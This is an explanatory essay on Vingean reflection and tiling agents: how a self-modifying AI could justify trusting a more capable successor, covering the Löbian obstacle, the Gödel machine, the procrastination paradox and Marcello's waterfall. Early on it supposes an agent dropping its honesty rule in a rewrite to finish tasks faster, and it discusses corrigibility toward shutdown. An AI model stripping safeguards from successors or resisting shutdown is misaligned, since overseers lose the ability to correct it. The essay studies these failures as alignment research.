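# Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason about a successor more capable than itself, and the case for funding the work retroactively

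## What is Vingean reflection?

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a cognitive system, often one's own future self, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. It matters most for an artificial agent that can build other agents or rewrite its own code, because such an agent has to decide whether to run a new, more capable version before it can know what that version will choose. Researchers have worked on the problem since about 2012, most of them at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

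The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a six-game match in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves; if they could have found those moves themselves, they could have beaten Kasparov without it. But they did know how it chose its moves. Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of its designers, attribute its success to, among other things, a purpose-built search chip, heavy use of parallel computing and a complex evaluation function, the rule that scores a position. The machine searches through possible continuations and chooses moves that lead to positions that score well. Anyone who knows this, and is satisfied that the scores track winning, has good reason to believe that it will try to win and be good at it. In *Vingean reflection*, a 2016 reference entry, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this belief as abstract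 yet well justified.

Suppose now that the maker is itself a machine, and that it is building something smarter than itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the maker cannot check what its creation would do in every situation, because if it could, the creation would not be any smarter. The Vingean principle is that an agent must therefore approve a smarter successor by reasoning about it abstractly, without predicting its actions in detail.

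The predecessor is the agent that decides, and the successor is the agent it decides about. Often they are the same agent at two different times. Yudkowsky's example is a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know in advance what the extra thinking will turn up, or there would be no point in doing it. But the player would not take the extra minute if those thoughts were going to aim at losing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more everyday example. Before visiting a new city, you might plan the drive but not your footsteps, because you trust your later self to manage those.

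A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to remove them from its successors, so that the same pattern repeats from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor. Suppose an agent is built never to deceive its operators but also wants to finish its tasks quickly. If it works out that a version of itself without the honesty rule would finish sooner, and it is free to build that version, the rule may not last beyond the first rewrite. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adds that a desirable property will seldom tile by itself. Any argument that it persists relies on other facts about the agent, which must also persist, so researchers usually need to examine the whole design.

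### Why expected-utility theory leaves the problem out

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent gives each possible outcome a utility, weights the utilities by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. This theory has trouble with successors because of what it assumes the agent already knows, even though a successor seems at first to be just one more thing to assign probabilities to.

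Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that more thinking alone could remove. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box. A ball goes in at the top, a Rube Goldberg machine inside pushes it about, and it comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but not to know exactly which machine it is and still be unsure where the ball will come out. That is because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Real reasoners can have the full blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

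A small decision tree shows how the assumption affects the problem of trusting a successor. Today, an agent can take a safe payment of 6 and stop, or it can enter a room with two doors and choose one tomorrow. The left door pays 10 if a certain very distant digit of π is odd, and the right door pays 10 if it is even. Today's agent has no time to compute the digit, but tomorrow's version will have a faster computer and will be able to.

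| Today | Tomorrow | Payoff if the digit is odd | Payoff if the digit is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payment | (no choice) | 6 | 6 |
| Enter the room | Left door | 10 | 0 |
| Enter the room | Right door | 0 | 10 |

The textbook method for such a tree is backward induction, which finds the best final choice, assigns its value to the point where the agent would face that choice, and then compares today's options. A logically omniscient agent can do this easily. If the digit is odd, for example, the agent already knows that and knows it will open the left door, so it values the room at 10 and walks in. But it has then made tomorrow's decision today, without needing the faster computer.

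An agent that isn't omniscient but must still decide today which door it will open tomorrow errs in the opposite direction. It thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it values each door at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. It therefore takes the 6 and turns down the room, even though its later self would have chosen the right door.

A sensible agent would reason differently: "Tomorrow I will compute the digit and open the right door, whichever that is." If it assigns probability *q* to its successor's opening the right door, the room is worth 10*q*, and going in is better whenever *q* is above 0.6. The agent doesn't need to know which door is right, but it has to base *q* on what it knows about the successor, such as whether the successor calculates correctly and whether it wants the 10. A successor that calculated correctly but wanted to lose would reliably open the wrong door. Vingean reflection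 is, in effect, the problem of how an agent could be justified in assigning a high *q*.

A defender of the standard theory can reply that the agent should treat the result of tomorrow's computation as an observation, like the fall of a coin, and write down a rule today, such as "if odd, go left; if even, go right." This works with two doors but not when the successor's situation is more complex. An agent that may face any of 20 observations, with 10 actions available for each, has 10²⁰ complete rules to choose between, and a chess game offers vastly more. Demski and Garrabrant call it strange to expect the smaller, earlier agent to search this far larger space on behalf of its bigger, later self. Demski and colleagues also object that when one calculation settles the entire policy, there is no separate later decision for the earlier agent to trust.

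Assuming logical omniscience therefore changes the problem substantially. Demski and Garrabrant write that, under this assumption, "my future actions are rational" means the same as "my future self will follow this one optimal policy, which I can predict". Fallenstein and Soares likewise concluded, in the 2015 paper that MIRI's *New report* announced, that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected-utility maximiser does not reflect the Vingean principle. *Vingean Reflection*, a write-up of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without having entirely planned its later ones. Any agent with limited computing power presumably has to be able to do this.

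### Who has to trust whom

In the examples so far, an agent reasons about its own future self. Demski and colleagues generalise this using a deliberately minimal definition of trust. One agent trusts another, relative to a specific set of possible modifications, if it does not prefer to make any of them when given the chance. The definition does not require the second agent to be good. Two agents with the same bad goal could trust each other completely, and a tiling result about them would show only that the goal would last.

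Demski and colleagues distinguish four directions of such trust. One is from AI to AI, where the question is whether safety properties survive. For example, if an AI system has access to its own code and a safeguard against causing catastrophic harm, we want to know that it will leave the safeguard in place when it edits the rest.

Whether an agent can trust its successor is a test of rationality, whatever either is made of, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another decision theory is in a sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because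 the prediction has already been made. But before the prediction is made, an agent that follows the theory would want to turn itself into one that takes only the closed box.

In the human-to-AI direction, the question is whether people would later have reason to wish that a system built to a particular proposal had been built differently. Most people have this question in mind when they talk about aligning AI with human interests. Demski and colleagues think this direction may matter even more than the first, because preserving a safety property is useful only once somebody has worked out which properties are worth preserving.

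The last direction of trust is from AI to human. If a person intends to shut a machine down, the machine should have no wish to prevent this, encourage it, or influence the person in any other way. Researchers call this disposition corrigibility. It fits the definition of trust if we treat the human's future decisions as something the machine could modify but prefers to leave alone.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice in any of the four areas.

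### Provability, consistency and soundness

Most of the early technical work replaced the vague idea of "good reason to believe" with formal proof. In these models, the predecessor builds a successor only if it can prove that doing so is safe or achieves some goal. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would ever act on formal proofs alone, but defended using proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein also note that engineers who need extremely high reliability, for instance in autopilot software, often turn to formal logic.

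Proof suits the Vingean principle because one proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that the square of every odd number is odd without squaring each one. Similarly, a predecessor might prove "for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe" without knowing which action the successor will take. Yudkowsky's rule for the whole approach is that the predecessor should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").

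A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of starting sentences called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, is the usual example. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a machine can check it line by line. Because a proof is a finite string of symbols, we can code it as a number. A theory about numbers can therefore express statements about proofs, including proofs in the theory itself. Logicians write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P*", or "*P* is provable".

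*P* might be a claim about a successor's behaviour, while □*P* is the claim that some string of symbols is a proof of *P* in the theory. Inferring *P* from □*P* therefore requires knowing something about the theory. This gap is easy to overlook, and much of the difficulty ahead comes from it.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. One can therefore add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction, even though the axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in a consistent but unsound theory might prove that a dangerous successor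 was safe without ever contradicting itself.

So a predecessor has good reason to care about soundness, and it would like to accept, for each sentence *P*, the principle □*P* → *P*, meaning that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. Soares and Fallenstein describe how the predecessor might naturally argue that its successor's reasoning is sound because it resembles the predecessor's own, which is sound. But a formal theory that proves □*P* → *P* about its own proofs, for every *P*, is inconsistent. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

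### From Vinge's wall to the end of MIRI's programme

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first ran into the problem while writing fiction. Early in his career he proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Campbell replied, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Decades later, Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, that writers who tried to extrapolate seriously from technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". He expected minds greater than human to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he quoted the statistician I. J. Good's remark from the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines.

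Vinge described a limit on people's ability to predict what comes after them. Good's machines would face a similar limit each time they designed a successor, and MIRI took up that version of the problem. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the first substantial paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the original research, then refined it substantially with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and again at another workshop in April 2013. The resulting draft, about 20,000 words long and written for mathematically literate readers, introduced the term "tiling" and the Vingean principle, named after Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda made Vingean reflection one of four topics in reliable agent design, and their 2015 paper surveyed MIRI's results to date. Progress after that was modest. In 2019,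 Demski and Garrabrant could point to results only for limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that aim only to reach a threshold of acceptability.

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, the home of this work, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that this type of research would yield significant results soon enough to matter. It praised some of the work as "stellar" and did not say that the work was mistaken. Abram Demski, a member of the team, was blunter in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, writing that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not yet secured funding, and had opened a page where readers could pay for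 his research directly. The work continued, with *Understanding Trust* coming out the following March. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE.

Research like this is slow, and its value is hard to judge beforehand. Funders usually pay for it with prospective grants, which they award before the work begins, based on a proposal. With retroactive funding, they pay after the work is done, and the amount depends on how valuable the work turned out to be.

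## Why can't a proof-based agent approve a successor like itself?

The Löbian obstacle is easiest to see in a very cautious agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a suggester-verifier agent, which takes a suggested action only after checking a proof that the action is at least as good as a default.

### An agent that acts only on proof

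The agent has a default policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. "Do nothing" is a natural default because it is unlikely to destroy the world, though it may not achieve much. The agent also has a suggester, an intelligent program that its designers don't fully trust. Given an observation, the suggester proposes an action, together with a formal proof in some theory T. A verifier checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. If the proof contains an error, or the suggester proposes nothing, the agent takes the default action.

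The proof must end in the target theorem, which states that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default action, given what the agent has just observed. Expected utility here is a number between 0 and 1, and its definition contains everything the agent believes about its environment. The agent doesn't have to calculate either expected utility to prove the theorem, much as one can prove that one sum is larger than another without adding up either. It only needs a definition of expected utility in the language of T. Fallenstein and Soares suggest using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as T.

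Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default. The agent either takes the default action or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and whatever a sound T proves is true. We can call this the designers' argument, because it is the reason a designer would build the agent.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues for requiring proof, where an engineer would accept tests, because risks add up over a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite carried its own one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, an agent that rewrote itself a thousand times would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Proofs add no separate risk at each step, as long as the axioms are true. They also suit reasoning about rewrites because a computer chip is a far more predictable environment than the world outside it.

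In this model, an action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so rewriting its own code and leaving it alone are both actions. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has to treat its future versions as part of the environment and convince itself that they will behave well. Other formal models avoid this problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a general intelligence, assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility.

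### The Gödel machine

The design closely resembles an earlier one, the theoretical computer that Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines*. That machine begins with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor. The other is a proof searcher, which works systematically through pairs of a possible rewrite of the machine's software and a possible proof. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function it is supposed to maximise. When the searcher proves that making a rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

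Schmidhuber argues that such a machine would not miss a better rewrite by taking the first small improvement it found, because "leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search. A proof that switching now is better than leaving the software alone is therefore also a proof that it is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would have found later. He concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and utility function.

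This theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. In general it needs them to be sound, since the target theorem has to be true. Either way, Schmidhuber makes the assumption about the machine from outside, and the machine may need to make it too.

Fallenstein and Soares recast the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose default is to remain a suggester-verifier agent with the same default. Their own agent can have a much simpler default, such as doing nothing. Despite this important difference, both agents face the same difficulty when they consider handing over to a successor.

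### Handing over to a successor

Suppose a suggester-verifier agent runs a pumping station and is considering a rewrite. The successor would have the same design but a better suggester. Its verifier would check proofs in a theory T′, which may be the same as T. After the handover, the station will take one more reading of the water level, which will be high with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.4. The successor's default is a standard pump setting worth 0.5 after either reading. If the predecessor declines the rewrite, its own default is also worth 0.5.

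Let *x* be the value of what the successor does after a high reading, and *y* the value after a low one. Handing over is then worth 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*. Fallenstein and Soares's general formula sums such products over every possible observation. It also has a term, set to zero in this example, for the chance that outside interference stops the machine from working as an agent that observes and then acts.

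Say that the successor would in fact find a setting worth 0.9 after a high reading, and nothing better than the default after a low one. Handing over is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, a large improvement on 0.5. The predecessor doesn't know these figures, because it doesn't know what the better suggester will come up with. But it doesn't need them. It only has to prove, in T, that 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* is at least 0.5, and it can try to do so by repeating the designers' argument:

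1. If the successor used its default after both readings, handing over would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is no worse than the predecessor's own default.
2. The successor's code lets it depart from its default only when it has a valid proof. So after each reading, either it takes the default or T′ proves that its action is worth at least 0.5.
3. Whatever T′ proves is true.
4. Therefore *x* ≥ 0.5 and *y* ≥ 0.5.
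5. Therefore 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* ≥ 0.5.

The last line is the target theorem, so the verifier accepts the proof and the agent hands control to its successor. As the Vingean principle requires, the agent never had to work out which setting the successor would choose.

The predecessor can establish line 1 by arithmetic and line 2 by reading the successor's code. Line 3 is the soundness assumption, which lets the predecessor go from "there is a proof in T′ that this action is worth at least 0.5" to "this action is worth at least 0.5".

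The argument can't proceed without line 3. The predecessor still knows that any departure from the default will come with a proof, but T can't show that the proof's conclusion is true, so it can't rule out that the action is worth 0. If the predecessor could vouch for the successor after a high reading but not after a low one, it could prove only that handing over is worth at least 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If it can't vouch for the successor after either reading, it can prove only that handing over is worth at least 0. It therefore keeps its default and forgoes a gain of 0.24, even though it has found nothing wrong with the successor, because it can't prove that the successor is good enough.

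### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Whether the predecessor can use line 3 depends on which theory each agent uses. The obvious choice is for both to use T, since an agent that only wants a better suggester has no reason to change its mathematics. Line 3 then becomes the principle □*P* → *P*, where □ means "provable in T", and the predecessor has to prove it in T itself.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to many theories besides Peano arithmetic. No consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer program could list its axioms.

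To see how this affects line 3, let *P* be the sentence "0 = 1". The principle then reads "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not equal to 1, this amounts to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. A theory that proved □*P* → *P* for every *P* would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Logicians can construct a theory that contains ZFC and has this principle about itself as an axiom, but that theory is inconsistent. It therefore proves every sentence, including every target theorem, so an agent that used it could approve any action.

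The agent at the pumping station needs the soundness assumption only for sentences about pump settings, not for sentences such as 0 = 1. Perhaps it could avoid the problem by assuming soundness only for the sentences it needs.

Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that, for the same kind of theory T, if T proves □*P* → *P*, then T proves *P*. In other words, T can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* names this result and Gödel's theorems as inspirations for provability logic, which studies what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability.

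The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." If we suppose the sentence is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so the moon is made of cheese. We have shown that *if* the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Formal theories of this kind avoid the paradox because, if they are consistent, they cannot define truth for their own sentences. They can define provability, however, and Löb's proof uses provability in place of truth.

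The proof relies on three facts about provability in T:

- (a) If T proves *A*, then T proves □*A*. A machine can check the proof of *A*, and T can reproduce the check.
- (b) T proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*). Given a proof of "if *A*, then *B*" and a proof of *A*, one can join them to make a proof of *B*.
- (c) T proves □*A* → □□*A*. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of T.

It also needs a self-referring sentence. For any *P*, a standard construction called the diagonal lemma produces a sentence *L* that T proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*, or "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Now assume that T proves □*P* → *P*. T then proves each of these lines:

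1. *L* → (□*L* → *P*), from the construction of *L*.
2. □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*), from line 2 by (b).
4. □*L* → □□*L*, by (c).
5. □*L* → □*P*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □*L* → *P*, from line 5 and the assumption that □*P* → *P*.
7. *L*, because line 6 is equivalent to *L*.
8. □*L*, from line 7 by (a).
9. *P*, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only in line 6, but it can't get past line 5 without it. Gödel's second theorem follows when *P* is "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and then, by Löb's theorem, would prove 0 = 1.

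In the pumping station example, suppose that switching all the pumps off after a high reading is worth only 0.1. Let *C* be the false sentence "switching off after a high reading is worth at least 0.5". The designers' argument requires the soundness assumption for every action the successor might take, and as far as the predecessor knows, the successor might switch the pumps off. The argument therefore requires □*C* → *C*. But if T proved □*C* → *C*, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove *C*. Since *C* is false, a sound theory cannot prove □*C* → *C*.

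Even if the predecessor knows that switching off is a bad idea and has calculated the 0.1, it still has to prove that the successor will never find a proof that switching off is a good idea. Proving that T has no proof of *C* would also prove that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including *C*, and T cannot prove its own consistency.

The same holds for every other setting. If T proved the soundness assumption for all of them, it would also prove that every setting is at least as good as the default after every reading. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, this would make the default the worst possible policy. If it were, the successor would not need a verifier, since no suggestion could do harm. Otherwise, T is unsound if it proves the assumption, and the argument cannot be completed if it doesn't.

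### Why checking the proofs one at a time does not help

If the successor shows the predecessor a proof in T that the fast setting is worth at least 0.5 after a high reading, the predecessor can check each line and use the result as its own theorem. It doesn't need a general belief that T is sound, because a proof in T is a proof in its own theory.

For any given string of symbols *s*, T can prove "if *s* is a proof of *C*, then *C*". Either *s* is not a proof of *C*, which T can confirm by checking it, or it is, in which case T can prove *C* by the same steps. But the designers' argument needs a single proof that covers every string. T can't build one by joining the separate proofs, because there are infinitely many strings and a proof in T must be finite. Löb's theorem shows that if T is sound, it cannot prove the general statement for any false sentence, including *C*.

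The predecessor can't get around this by checking only the proofs that matter, because it has to decide before the successor has found them. Running the successor's suggester in advance on every possible observation would mean making the successor's decisions for it. At a station with 100 on/off sensors, this would also take about 10³⁰ runs. Checking only a sample would leave some risk at every rewrite.

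The predecessor could instead stay on and check each proof before the successor acts. This works, but the "successor" is then just a new suggester, and the old agent is still in charge. The agent also still has to prove today, in order to prefer this arrangement to its default, that it will do well to act tomorrow on proofs it hasn't yet seen. Tomorrow's version of the agent uses T as well, so the designers' argument again needs the soundness assumption.

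### What this means for the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares apply the same reasoning to the Gödel machine and find two difficulties, one of which is the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot use the designers' argument to justify rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory. It could accept only successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

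The other difficulty comes from the machine's default, which is to carry on as it is. To rewrite itself, the machine has to prove that rewriting is better than this default, so it needs to prove an upper limit on how well the default would do. This is hard because the machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, which is also why it cannot rule out a disastrous successor. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier might accept any proposal, and the proof searcher might happen to propose the best one. So even if the machine finds a rewrite worth 0.9, it can't prove that this is strictly better than the default, which for all it can show is worth just as much or more.

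Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version of the machine, which rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. It could then adopt a rewrite that is provably as good as anything the default could achieve, but that is still a high standard for an ordinary improvement to meet.

It is harder to say how much this obstacle limits the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber notes that it is easy to devise simple tasks for which the required proofs are short, and Fallenstein and Soares's argument doesn't contradict that. For such tasks, the machine may be able to put a limit on the default's value in some other way. The obstacle does seem to matter for his suggestion that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. A faster searcher finds more proofs, and the natural reason for wanting more proofs is that acting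 on them tends to go well. The machine can't use that reason in general. It may have another, for instance that the change will leave more time for an ordinary problem solver that provably benefits from it, but someone would have to find such a reason for each kind of improvement.

### Is the trouble only that some safe changes have no proof?

The Löbian obstacle is easy to confuse with a more familiar limit on formal methods, which is that an agent that insists on proof will reject some safe changes. This happens because any consistent theory of this kind leaves some true sentences unproved, as Gödel showed. Similarly, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe.

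All of this is true, but it need not be much of a problem for the agent. Engineers prove that particular programs are correct even though no general method works for all programs, partly by writing programs that are easy to reason about. An agent that designs its own successor can do the same. It loses some good designs that are too hard to reason about and chooses from the rest.

Schmidhuber says his machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and he thinks this should not worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But humans can do more when the problem is the Löbian obstacle. The designers' two-sentence argument for building the predecessor applies word for word to a successor with the same design, and they would happily accept it, but the predecessor can't. The successor it rejects may be an exact copy of itself, or the same program with a slightly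 better suggester.

The agent can sometimes approve a successor by analysing what it will do, without relying on the designers' argument. Suppose the proposed successor follows a fixed rule of using the fast setting, worth 0.8, after a high reading and the standard setting, worth 0.5, after a low one. The predecessor calculates 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and approves it. It doesn't need to assume that anything is sound, because this successor won't act on proofs it has yet to find.

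This answer works well for successors whose behaviour the predecessor can analyse directly. It is less convincing for a successor that will design its own successors. The predecessor would have to analyse every later version in detail, including those that more capable agents design using principles it has never come across. It seems more promising to reason that each version will be safe because the one before it approves only safe successors, but this means relying on the later versions' proofs without seeing them. The disagreement is then about whether a real system would ever have to depend on this kind of reasoning, which Löb's theorem cannot settle.

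Computer scientists still propose requiring proofs for changes. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes this for software that can inspect and modify itself, and argues that it would make properties of the whole system provable. People who build such software can supply the soundness assumption from outside the system. The Löbian obstacle arises when the software has to use its own theory to justify handing control to a version that relies on the same theory.

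The designers believe that T is sound, so they could add "whatever T proves is true" to the predecessor's axioms. The predecessor would then have a stronger theory, and line 3 would hold for any successor that used T. But the successor would lack the new axiom, so it could not approve a copy of itself in the same way. If the successor had the new axiom too, the predecessor would face the original problem again, because it would need to know that the stronger theory was sound.

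## Can the agent trust its successor without putting the task off forever?

If the designers ignore Löb's theorem and give the agent a theory that proves its own soundness, the theory will be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe a very simple task on which even a practical agent would run into the inconsistency.

### The button

The agent wants to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons, "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have proved that I will press it later. Either way I will press it eventually, so I can wait." It reasons this way at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

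No single delay does any harm, since an agent that waited today and pressed the button tomorrow would get exactly what it wanted. The harm comes when every version relies on the next, so the button is never pressed.

The formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent. There is one possible observation and there are two actions, pressing and waiting. The default is to press, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step turns out to be worth. To wait, the agent therefore needs a proof in T of the sentence *W*, "waiting is worth at least 1". It can argue as follows:

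1. If the agent presses at the next step, waiting now is worth 1, so *W* is true.
2. If the agent waits at the next step, its verifier must have accepted a proof of *W* in T.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so *W* is true in that case too.
4. Therefore *W*.

This is the designers' argument from the pumping station, and line 3 is again the soundness assumption, □*W* → *W*. With that assumption, the verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits.

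If the agent always waits, the definition of waiting's value is circular. Waiting is worth whatever the next choice is worth, and the next choice is also to wait. Any value from 0 to 1 satisfies this definition. The soundness assumption lets the agent conclude that the value is 1, although an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Now let T be ZFC, which does not prove its own soundness. The agent can't use line 3, so this argument gives it no reason to wait, and it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The same weakness kept the pumping station from getting a good upgrade, but here it leads the agent to press the button. A repair has to give the agent enough trust to accept the upgrade, but not so much that it leaves the button to its successors forever.

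The example matters even though no real machine has infinitely many steps. A deadline would fix it, because if step 100 is the last, the agent at step 100 has nobody to leave the button to. But an agent that needs a deadline to reach the right answer is still using a bad argument, and it may use the same argument where the mistake is harder to see. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* defends idealised problems of this kind with an analogy to chess. Describing a machine that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but anyone who can't describe it is confused about chess. The button argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, not formal logic, and a version of it arises for agents that use probabilities.

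### Seven rewrites and no more

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "whatever T₀ proves is true", let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. T₇ then proves that T₆ is sound, so an agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆.

Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if we assume ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show ZFC itself is consistent.

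An agent that starts with T₇ also gets the button pressed. The T₇ version waits because it can trust a successor that uses T₆, and the versions down to T₁ wait for the same reason. The T₀ version has no weaker theory in the sequence to give a successor, so it presses the button at the eighth step.

The design escapes the paradox because the agent can justify only finitely many rewrites, which is also the design's main drawback. After seven rewrites, the agent can't use the designers' argument to justify another. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Even an infinite starting index doesn't remove the limit, because any strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals, the numbers used to count past infinity, ends after finitely many steps.

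Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less mathematics. Suppose T₀ were Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC. T₀ could then prove that any particular Goodstein sequence, a number sequence that often grows enormously before it falls, eventually reaches zero, but it would take T₁ to prove that they all do. An agent that moved from T₁ to T₀ to get a faster suggester would no longer be able to prove that general theorem.

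### Marcello's waterfall

To keep the indices from running out, we could let them rise, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever. The obvious definition of Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus "whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". But these theories all have the same form, so T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. So T₀ can prove that if it proved 0 = 1, T₁ would too. Since T₀ assumes that whatever T₁ proves is true, it can conclude that it never proves 0 = 1. T₀ has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

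Marcello Herreshoff found a way to block this argument, and researchers call the result Marcello's waterfall. It adds a condition to the extra axioms of Tₙ, so that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true *unless the number n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC*. Peano arithmetic can settle by computation whether any particular number codes such a proof. It can prove that 5 doesn't, for example, so T₅ trusts T₆ completely. But to shift every proof up by one index, T₀ would need to prove that *no* number codes a contradiction, which means that ZFC is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that. If ZFC is consistent, so are all the theories in the waterfall.

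An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which can approve one that uses Tₙ₊₂, and so on forever. The waterfall escapes the Löbian obstacle without using any theory weaker than Peano arithmetic.

A sequence of theories in which each trusts the next does not escape the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes a row of agents, one for each theory, that all want somebody to press a button. Each agent looks for a proof that a later one will press it, and presses the button itself only if it finds no proof. Since each theory trusts the next, every agent finds a proof, and nobody presses the button.

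The waterfall's theories also prove that ZFC is inconsistent. If we add to T₀ the assumption that no number codes a contradiction in ZFC, it can shift its proofs after all, which leads to a contradiction. So T₀ proves that some number does code one. If ZFC is consistent, T₀ is therefore unsound, even though it is consistent and can prove, for each particular number, that the number doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC.

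### Why no other waterfall of full trust can work

A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that the problem doesn't depend on the particular condition Herreshoff chose. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) states that if each theory in an infinite sequence of theories extending Peano arithmetic proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists this note among seven from a December 2013 workshop.

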